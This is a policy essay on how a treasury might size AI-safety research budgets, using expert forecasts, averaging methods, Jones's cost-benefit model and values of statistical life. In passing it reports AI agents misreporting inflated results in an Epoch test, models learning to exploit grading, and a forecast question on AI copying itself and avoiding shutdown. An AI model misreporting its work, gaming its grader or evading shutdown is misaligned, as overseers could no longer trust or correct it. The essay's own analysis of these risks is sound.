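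The questions about harm had a similar problem. One group of respondents gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Another group was asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Either the groups differed by chance or, more probably, mentioning a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

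Critics object to the framing of the whole survey. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many questions start from an existential-risk perspective and ask how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt went further and called the work part of a "well-funded panic campaign". An organisation's funding doesn't show that its results are wrong, but a treasury should not rely on a single wording, since different wordings produced answers of 5% and 10%.

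FRI's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, collects monthly forecasts from about 340 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. In its first results, published in 2025, the experts gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Unlike a one-off survey, the panel questions the same people repeatedly, so a funder can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right.

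Evidence on whether research can help is newer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and excessive flattery. The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Existing tests can measure these faults, and the agents in Epoch's experiment misreported their results when they struggled, so we learn little from this about faults that are hard to detect. The study does show that the four disputes affect each other, because faster AI progress may bring danger sooner and also make some safety research much cheaper.

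### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. The experts' forecasts about AI were more accurate, but FRI found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-run risk. The treasury therefore can't settle the argument about catastrophe by siding with the group that better predicted AI's progress in mathematics.

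The AI Impacts survey also looks too cautious. Transformer notes that the survey's respondents expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model by itself as soon as 2028, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment were already training models in 2026.

But forecasters have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, some expected a sharp acceleration. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls thinking there were reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by that August. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Progress was faster than its historical rate, but the sharp acceleration did not happen.

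*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast of AI time horizons at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February a new model scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra decided the forecast was too low and raised it to more than 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks and Cotra had doubted that the old ones could measure such long horizons. Still, the episode is a reason not to rewrite a ten-year budget after one striking result, particularly one this uncertain.

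The AI Futures Project, which wrote the influential *AI 2027* scenario about AI rapidly taking over AI research, has revised its forecasts repeatedly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole team expected AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's Anthropic report as the biggest single reason. The team took that report to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That looks like a serious miss, though the 1.7 figure is an uncertain estimate, not a measured outcome.

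Forecasts for a year or two ahead have been wrong by large factors in both directions, so a treasury's plan is poor if it works only when the central forecast is right.

### What people expected in November 2026

Some of the disagreement in late 2026 is about when advanced AI will arrive. The podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month.

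Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, is more worried about what such systems would do. According to Forbes Australia's report on the Hinton Lectures, he sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years, because training rewards models for scoring well instead of helping people, and models are learning to exploit the grading. The inflated results in Epoch's test are a small example of this behaviour, but they don't show that a more capable system would try to take control.

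Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. But they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They take AI-automated research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

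These disagreements call for different evidence. Patel and Erdil disagree about dates, so measurements over the next two years should favour one of them. Christiano and Kapoor's group could agree on every test score and still disagree about the danger. They might even support budgets of the same size, but Christiano's concerns would point towards research on training and control, while Kapoor's group would favour institutions that can withstand failures.

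### Asking for forecasts a treasury can use

The treasury should begin with questions that will have clear answers, such as "Before 1 January 2029, will Epoch AI report that a model achieved at least 90% of the gain of a human training method it had not seen?" A vaguer question, such as "Will AI be able to do research by 2029?", would let Patel and Erdil both claim to have been right. The best result on Epoch's test in October 2026 was 15%, so forecasters have a known starting point. The question also needs a fallback, such as a named panel that decides the answer if Epoch stops running the test. Tests become less useful as models improve, and the newer models Epoch tested had apparently already learned the answer to this one.

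The questions should also be about capabilities that matter to the budget. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a discussion among about 80 policymakers and experts. Participants thought ordinary benchmarks were poor guides to strategic risk and preferred thresholds such as automating research or working independently for long periods. Wording affected the answers in the AI Impacts survey, so it is also sensible to word important questions differently for different people and see whether the answers agree.

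The next step is to ask for a range instead of a date. Cotra's January forecast is a good example, giving a median and a percentile on either side. A median alone can mislead. A funder who heard only Erdil's median of 2040 might decide that nothing urgent would happen during a ten-year programme. But in the same debate, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That chance of something so important within three years ought to affect the budget.

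The treasury should then look for disagreements that would change its decision. The table of the advisers' answers shows where their current opinions differ in this way. FRI used a similar method for future evidence, asking each participant how their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would change if a near-term question resolved one way or the other. One of its best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. FRI expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. Such questions can still be worth tracking, and some can serve as triggers for spending, but a treasury shouldn't postpone its decision in the hope that the camps will soon agree.

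Finally, officials should present each camp's view separately in their advice to ministers, with its forecast range, its reasons and the budget that follows from them. If officials report only an average, ministers can't tell whether everyone holds a moderate view or half the experts are alarmed and the rest are unconcerned.

### Pooling the forecasts

Sometimes a formula needs a single number, and the choice of averaging method can then determine the budget. For forecasts of 20% and 0.1%, roughly the final medians of FRI's two camps, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is about 10%.

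The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.25, and 0.1% gives odds of about 0.001. Their product is 0.00025, and the square root of that is about 0.0158. This converts back to a probability of about 1.6%, less than a sixth of the ordinary average.

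For the treasury's two advisers, the two averages differ by a factor of about five:

| Method | Pooled chance of catastrophe | Value of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | about 1 in 2,000 | about £71 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | about 1 in 10,000 | about £14 million |

The programme costs £20 million, so the treasury would fund it under the first method and reject it under the second, even though the advisers' views are the same in both cases.

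Which average is right depends on why the advisers differ. If the treasury thinks that one of them has the correct model of the world, and that each is equally likely to be the one who does, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. If it thinks that both are making noisy estimates from similar evidence, the geometric mean is more attractive. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää et al., 2014) found that methods built on averaging log-odds beat simple averages on questions about world affairs. However, those questions were resolved within months, and few involved chances as small as 1 in 100,000.

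People could also exploit each method. If the sceptic lowers their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, because nearly all of it comes from the worried adviser's estimate. But the geometric mean falls tenfold, which cuts the programme's value from £14 million to £1.4 million, even though nobody could produce evidence to distinguish the sceptic's two figures. An alarmist, on the other hand, can dominate the arithmetic mean by giving a very high estimate.

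Who is in the pool also matters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs almost matched professional forecasters, but a team of all 274 did much worse. Organisers can pick the best programs because each has a record of scored forecasts. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so the treasury should calculate both averages. If they lead to different decisions, as they do here, the treasury should not present either as the experts' view.

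### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of human extinction by AI at all. They describe three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count similar past events, but there is no suitable set of past events for human extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from well-tested physics, but AI has no comparable theory. The third way is subjective judgement, which they regard as feelings presented as numbers. They also argue that a government owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's private estimate is not such a reason.

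The surveys support them well. Researchers who rate a narrower outcome as more likely than a broader one have not worked out their probabilities carefully. FRI's data also show no clear link between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their long-run views, which removes the obvious way to decide whom to trust.

Defenders of forecasting can point to its record elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasting questions and contracts, in which events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, and forecasts of rare catastrophes are especially hard to check. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade and another gives it 1 in 100,000, a decade without one is almost equally likely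 under both forecasts, so it would take thousands of years of observation to tell which is more accurate.

A treasury can't avoid estimating the risk by refusing to write down a number. If it accepts the other figures but rejects the £20 million programme because it doesn't think the risk is high enough, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 7,000. Lashkari, who lists several biases in the survey evidence, similarly urges economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data.

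Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the decision should then depend on reasons that don't need a probability. Such reasons are often available. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion doubted that any one timeline could support policy, but many favoured "no-regrets" preparations that would be useful in many different futures. The objection also has less force against research grants than against a ban on new models, because a mistaken grant wastes some public money but doesn't restrict what people may do, as a ban would.

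The argument is convincing against putting 10%, or 1.6%, into a formula and treating the result as the value of a programme, but much less so against forecasts of specific capabilities over the next few years, which people can score and correct. For estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the treasury should check whether the whole range lies on one side of the switching value. Its two advisers' estimates fall on opposite sides, so it will need a way to choose without an agreed probability.

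## Estimating what reducing the risk is worth

Even if the treasury's two advisers agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, ministers would still have to decide how much lowering that chance is worth. So far the treasury has multiplied expected deaths by £2 million. Safety regulators have used figures like this for decades, and several researchers have recently used them to argue that governments should spend far more on AI risk.

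### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money a government assigns to preventing one expected death. It isn't a price for any particular person. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay £200 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million.

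In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Researchers can ask people directly, or they can look at how much people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of a statistical life in 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

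British officials call the same idea the value of a prevented fatality. All government departments use one figure, which rises each year with inflation and real incomes, according to a Treasury answer published by Parallel Parliament. The London Economic puts the figure at about £1.8 million and reports a study that argued for £8.59 million. The hypothetical treasury's £2 million is therefore conventional, but some experts would call it much too low.

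In a UK government paper on risks to life and health, Moore and Bateman describe the measure as a way to value small changes in the risk of death. Large changes are harder to value, because few people could raise £2 million to avoid certain death and hardly anyone would accept certain death for that sum. The method is still reasonable for a grave danger if the programme changes each person's risk only slightly.

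### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) presents the best-known economic model of the problem. In the model, identical people face one danger. After $T$ years, AI either kills everyone or the danger passes for good. Until then, people can spend a share $s$ of their income on reducing the risk, and they consume the rest. In the basic version, they care only about their own lives, not about future generations.

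Spending reduces the risk, $\delta$, like this:

$$\delta(s) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-as}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and $\varphi$ is the share of that risk that money could remove. The last term shrinks as spending rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, until only the irremovable risk is left. The number $a$ sets how fast it shrinks. Jones derives $a$ from $\xi$, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on the problem. This gives $a = -T\ln(1-\xi)$, which is roughly $\xi T$ when $\xi$ is small.

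With income set to 1, people choose $s$ to maximise

$$u(1-s) + \big(1-\delta(s)\big)\,\beta V$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction they get from consumption, $V$ is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and $\beta$ is a discount for having to wait. At the best level of spending, giving up a little more consumption would cost exactly as much as the extra safety is worth. Economists call this the first-order condition:

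$$u'(1-s) = -\delta'(s)\,\beta V$$

The left side is the satisfaction lost with the last pound of consumption, and the right side is the value of the extra chance of survival that the pound buys. Putting the risk function into this condition gives

$$e^{as} = a\,\varphi\,\delta_0\,\frac{\beta V}{u'(1-s)}$$

which a computer can solve. Jones also gives an approximation for small budgets that is easier to understand:

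$$s \approx W - \frac{1}{\xi T}, \qquad W = \varphi\,\delta_0\,\frac{\beta V}{u'(1)}$$

$W$ is the amount people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's income. The second term is a penalty that grows as spending becomes less effective. If the penalty is larger than $W$, the formula gives a negative share, and the best policy is to spend nothing. This happens when

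$$\xi T \times W < 1$$

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, which Jones described in slides from August 2025 as reducing the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Jones lowers this multiple because the danger is ten years away, when a 40-year-old would have only about 30 of their 40 remaining years left to lose. After discounting at 1% a year as well, the multiple is about 120.

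$W$ is then half of 1% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. The penalty is 0.2, so the approximation gives 40% of GDP. The approximation isn't accurate for such a large share, because people value each pound more as they have less left to spend. The exact answer is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67%.

Jones then changed the assumptions one at a time. Halving the risk reduces the best budget to 8.3% of GDP, and so does halving the value of life. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best budget falls to 5.9%. The best annual budget is higher when the period of danger is shorter, at 16.9% for five years against 10.2% for twenty, because there are fewer years in which to spend the money.

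### From 10 million answers to one budget

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones drew them at random in the 10 million simulations. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period of danger from 5 to 20 years. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the best budget was zero in only 13% of runs.

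The 8.1% figure comes from runs in which people know the true risk and effectiveness before they choose a budget. A real government has to choose one budget before it knows either. It should choose the budget with the highest average benefit across all the runs, which is about 10.6% of GDP with Jones's equations and ranges. This is higher than 8.1% because spending too little in a dangerous run leads to a great many expected deaths, while spending too much in a safe one wastes only money. For the US, the difference between the two budgets is more than $750 billion a year.

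A more serious problem makes both figures too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, but on Jones's own figures, eliminating all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP, so people would be better off spending nothing. The model seems to mix units. It measures income in ten-year blocks, so an income of 1 means a decade's GDP, but it measures the value of life in single years of consumption.

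In consistent units, a life is worth 12 decades of consumption instead of 120, and $W$ is 0.06. The test for spending nothing then gives 5 × 0.06 = 0.3, well below 1, so the best budget in the baseline is zero. The best budget would also be zero in most of the 10 million runs, and for a government that had to choose without knowing which run was right.

This correction doesn't refute Jones's broader argument for spending more. If the risk over the decade were 5%, with everything else unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 8% of GDP a year. The baseline assumption about what money can do is also pessimistic, since spending a full year of American output, over $30 trillion, would remove only a quarter of the risk. A budget of a few billion dollars might be well worth it if it could pay for unusually promising work, even when a vast budget isn't.

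Jones has a rougher calculation that allows for this. It assumes that 1% more spending reduces the risk by at least 0.01%, however small the budget. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the best budget is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP. Spreading the cost over ten years, as the correction requires, reduces this to 0.18%. That is still around $56 billion a year for the US, thousands of times what Congress gives its AI testing centre. Gilson quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", which may well be true. But the evidence for it has to come from what safety work can achieve, because the value of life alone isn't enough to show it.

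### Pricing a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of measures the US government could take against the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI is, as a whole, worth its cost. They estimate that the measures would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

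The benefit follows in four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The measures reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may arrive only at the end of the decade. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

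The value of life and the discount rate are both cautious. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds that all fit the evidence we have about our own, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This explains what the claim means but isn't evidence that it is true.

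Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion of the $400 billion, or 2.5%, for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go toward protection against pandemics, including about $120 billion for a network to check waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. They don't break down the benefits among the three dangers, so the list as a whole could pass the test even if the AI research achieved nothing.

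By Shulman and Thornley's figures, reducing the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it reduced that chance by about 0.0015 points. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century, or roughly 1% per decade. The work would therefore need to remove about 0.15% of the risk from AI over a decade.

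Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP would come to about $25 trillion over ten years, about 2,500 times Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion, even though both calculations start from a risk of about 1% per decade and use standard American values of life. Mixed units explain some of the gap. Most of the rest arises because Shulman and Thornley estimate the price of particular work and check that it is worth buying, while Jones looks for the point at which further spending stops being worthwhile. Jones assumes that there will always be something useful to buy before that point is reached.

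A country could hardly spend 8% of GDP on safety research. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect AI development, which makes it hard to treat safety as a separate purchase. A slowdown could plausibly cost several per cent of GDP, but in lost growth rather than research spending.

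In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept in exchange for much faster growth. For growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the answer depends almost entirely on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people. The planner would accept a 45% risk if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The acceptable risk falls to 0.28% under their preferred, more cautious assumption (a misprint in their text gives 0.0028%), and to about 0.001% under an even more cautious one. They conclude that even unlikely catastrophes justify substantial investment in safety research, though they warn that economists have little experience of applying such formulas to human survival. A treasury deciding on research grants can avoid most of this difficulty, because a grant doesn't require anyone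 to give up the growth.

### The treasury's calculation

The hypothetical treasury, with its 70 million residents, can now do its own sums. The worried adviser's estimate gives the average resident a 0.01% chance of dying in the one catastrophe discussed so far. Many published forecasts are higher, so the treasury replaces the advisers' estimates with one figure for each of three futures, covering every kind of AI catastrophe:

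| Future | Average resident's risk of death over ten years | Expected deaths | Value of removing all the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI levels off | 0.001% | 700 | £1.4 billion |
| Middle: rapid progress, gradual adoption | 0.1% | 70,000 | £140 billion |
| Fast: AI takes over AI research | 2% | 1.4 million | £2.8 trillion |

These risks are invented but not outlandish. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, or between 2% and 3% per decade if spread evenly.

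Officials offer ministers three budgets. Spending £50 million a year would remove 0.2% of the risk, £250 million would remove 0.6%, and £1 billion would remove 1.2%. Each extra pound achieves less than the one before, because the best projects get money first. Subtracting the cost over ten years from the value of the lives saved gives the net benefit in each future:

| Annual budget | Cost over ten years | Slow | Middle | Fast |
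|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £0.5 billion | –£0.50 billion | –£0.22 billion | +£5.1 billion |
| £250 million | £2.5 billion | –£2.49 billion | –£1.66 billion | +£14.3 billion |
| £1 billion | £10 billion | –£9.98 billion | –£8.32 billion | +£23.6 billion |

Every budget loses money in the slow and middle futures, and every budget pays for itself many times over in the fast one. The decision therefore depends on how likely the fast future is. Suppose the treasury gives it a probability $p$ and divides the rest equally between slow and middle. If the fast future doesn't happen, the £50 million programme loses £359 million on average. It breaks even when

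$$p \times 5{,}100 = (1-p) \times 359$$

with both sums in millions of pounds, which gives a $p$ of about 6.6%. Comparing each budget with the next one up gives the other switching values:

| Chance of the fast future | Budget with the highest expected value |
|---|---|
| Below 6.6% | Nothing |
| 6.6% to 15.7% | £50 million a year |
| 15.7% to 43% | £250 million a year |
| Above 43% | £1 billion a year |

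The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble its rapid-progress scenario, and Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Either figure would point to £250 million a year. However, neither forecast included a 2% risk of death. Someone could expect AI to take over AI research and still think the result will be fairly safe.

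The treasury would get different answers if it averaged the best budget for each future, as a reader might do with Jones's simulations. The best budget is nothing in the slow and middle futures and £1 billion a year in the fast one. At a 5% chance of the fast future, the average is £50 million a year, although spending nothing has the highest expected value. At a 50% chance, the average is £500 million a year, half of what the treasury should spend.

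This calculation leaves out discounting, which HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* recommends for comparing costs and benefits that arise at different times. Many of the benefits would come later than the costs, so discounting would raise the switching values somewhat. Using a higher value of a life would lower them by more. If the treasury used £8.59 million per life instead of £2 million, the £50 million programme would pay for itself even if the fast future were impossible.

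The risk in the fast future is large, but the programmes would reduce it only slightly. Even £1 billion a year would reduce the average resident's risk by 0.024 percentage points, or about 1 in 4,000. This isn't far from the 1-in-10,000 changes that researchers often ask people to value, so the treasury can reasonably apply the method here.

### Is extinction just a very large number of deaths?

All of these calculations value a catastrophe by adding up individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that neither road safety nor Covid policy involved the possible end of humanity, so the values that governments take from such cases may not apply to extinction. Chevalier calculates that US spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per American life, which suggests that governments value preventing extinction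 less than those cases would imply.

There are also reasons to value reducing the risk more. Growiec and Prettner argue that humanity may reasonably be more averse to extinction than individuals are to their own deaths, because children can replace individuals who die but cannot replace a whole species. Low spending on asteroid defence is weak evidence of what people want. Chevalier cites a survey in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities.

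Adding up deaths also leaves out disasters in which few people die. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and a dangerous concentration of political power, but neither Jones's model nor the treasury's table includes them. A government worried about these would have to value them separately. For the country's own residents, though, the sum of individual deaths is a reasonable starting point, since most of the catastrophes the treasury wants to prevent would leave survivors.

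### Future generations and tiny probabilities

The right budget may be much larger if extinction also matters because it prevents future people from living. Jones added one future generation, the same size as the present population, with each life worth twice as much as an average living person's remaining years. This triples the value at stake and raises his baseline from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Tripling the benefits in the treasury's calculation would reduce the switching value for the smallest programme from 6.6% to about 0.5%. But tripling them overstates the effect, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population doesn't prevent later generations from existing.

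Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, would count many more generations than one. Shulman and Thornley object that if the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, a government would have to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't accept this, and Shulman and Thornley don't think a democracy should impose it on them.

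They also think it would achieve little. The most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already living. Counting only those people reduces the $646 billion benefit to $517 billion, which is still more than the cost. They would instead base spending on future generations on what Americans are willing to pay to protect them. If that averaged $5 per person a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges.

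Counting only the living also partly solves a well-known problem with expected value, that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. It limits the treasury's greatest possible loss to 70 million lives at £2 million each, or £140 trillion, whereas counting an unlimited number of future people would remove that limit. If someone warns of a one-in-a-billion chance that everyone will die, the expected loss is £140,000, and no treasury would launch a research programme over that. The £50 million programme removes 0.2% of the risk, so it needs an expected loss of £250 billion to break even, equivalent to a 1 in 560 chance of everyone dying within ten years.

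The cap only partly removes the difficulty. If the fast future has a 10% chance, it accounts for over 80% of the £50 million programme's expected benefit, and nobody can check the 2% risk of death on which that figure depends. If the risk were 0.2%, the programme would break even only if the fast future had an 86% chance. When people can't agree on the probabilities, some economists choose by giving extra weight to the worst plausible estimate.

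### Letting other countries pay

Chevalier also doubts that a country would get full value for its money, because other governments would be tempted to let it pay. Costly limits on AI development could even backfire if poorer countries took the chance to develop AI faster. Jones's model includes neither problem because it treats everybody as a single decision-maker.

Free-riding is a good reason to expect too little spending in total, but it doesn't mean that any one country should refuse to spend. Shulman and Thornley count only American lives, and the treasury likewise counts only its own country's residents. If a programme's benefits to those residents exceed its cost, it is worth funding even if foreigners get most of the benefit for nothing. The exception is research that somebody else would have funded anyway, because the treasury's money then buys less than it appears to.

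Sharing the cost can also make a programme worthwhile when no country would fund it alone. In the middle future, the £50 million-a-year programme costs £500 million over ten years and saves lives worth £280 million to the treasury. If a second country of the same size paid half, each would spend £250 million for a benefit of £280 million. Cost-sharing suits research better than it suits limits on development, because a country gives up no commercial advantage by helping to pay for research.

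### Cheaper ways to save lives

A health minister might object that hospitals could save more people with the same money. In the middle future, the £50 million programme prevents 140 expected deaths at about £3.6 million each. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is roughly £90,000 per year of life. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) reports that NICE, the body that decides which treatments the English health service should offer, generally uses a value of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health. The Department of Health uses £70,000 in its own appraisals, so the programme is too expensive by either standard.

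Shulman and Thornley's list comes close to failing a similar test. If a healthy year of life is valued at $100,000, the benefit falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, the list as a whole would fail on their most cautious assumptions, though they believe many individual measures would still pass. They reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s. This criticism is fair, but a minister with a fixed budget still has to consider what else the money could do.

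If the treasury valued a year of life at £25,000, in the middle of NICE's range, each death prevented would be worth £1 million instead of £2 million. The smallest programme would then need about a 16% chance of the fast future to break even, up from 6.6%. But in the fast future, it would prevent 2,800 expected deaths at about £180,000 each, or £4,500 per year of life, far cheaper than most treatments NICE would approve. The comparison with hospitals therefore depends on both the forecast and the assumption that £50 million a year removes 0.2% of the risk. If the programme removed only 0.02%, it would cost about £45,000 per year of life even in the fast future, and the health minister would have the better case.

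## Estimating how much risk research can remove

The treasury's calculation assumes that spending £250 million a year for ten years would remove 0.6% of the risk, which is an invented figure. Officials could use surveys to defend valuing a life at £2 million, and they could at least collect forecasts of the danger, but nobody has measured what share of that danger a research programme removes. Jones let the removable share be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

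Funding reduces the risk only if it pays for researchers and computing power, the researchers find something useful, AI developers adopt their findings, and the findings then prevent some harm. There is reasonable evidence for the first step and very little for the last.

### Can the field absorb the money?

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). The Institute for Progress put the cost of a specialist at about $350,000 (roughly £260,000) a year, including overheads. At that price, £50 million a year would employ about 190 people, £250 million about 950, and £1 billion about 3,800, more than six times the 2025 workforce. If the treasury tried to spend £1 billion a year quickly, it would have to hire weaker candidates or outbid other funders for the same people.

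Those funders are expanding too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* covers 11 of them, which gave a little over $500 million in 2025 and may give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures are rough and count some money twice. The funders have about 110 staff working on AI safety, so each staff member would handle about $16 million in grants in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation may give $250 million with a team of two.

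Staff shortages already affect what funders do. Coefficient Giving, the largest of the 11, stopped taking applications for its AI governance call in January 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* explains that the organisation wanted more of its staff to look for important gaps themselves. The Next Web reports that Coefficient Giving regards its recent funding increase as a one-off, so the 2026 total may not last.

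*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders gave much more. In the central scenario, annual funding rises 31-fold between 2025 and 2028, to $6.84 billion, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. Capacity doesn't catch up with funding until 2033. These results depend on assumptions about donors and hiring, and on a narrow definition of AI safety. The bulletin's broader total for 2026 is already about twice the modeled usable amount for 2028. Either much of that money is for work outside the model's definition, or the field is absorbing money faster than modeled.

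Another way to look for spare capacity is to count good proposals that go unfunded. AISI shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more applications to the Alignment Project and funded 60. If the other 41 all deserved funding, grants averaging £450,000 would have cost about £18 million, less than a month's spending at £250 million a year. Even funding all 800 would have cost about £360 million. However, the size of a fund affects who applies. A researcher who wants £20 million for a new laboratory won't apply to a fund with a £1 million limit.

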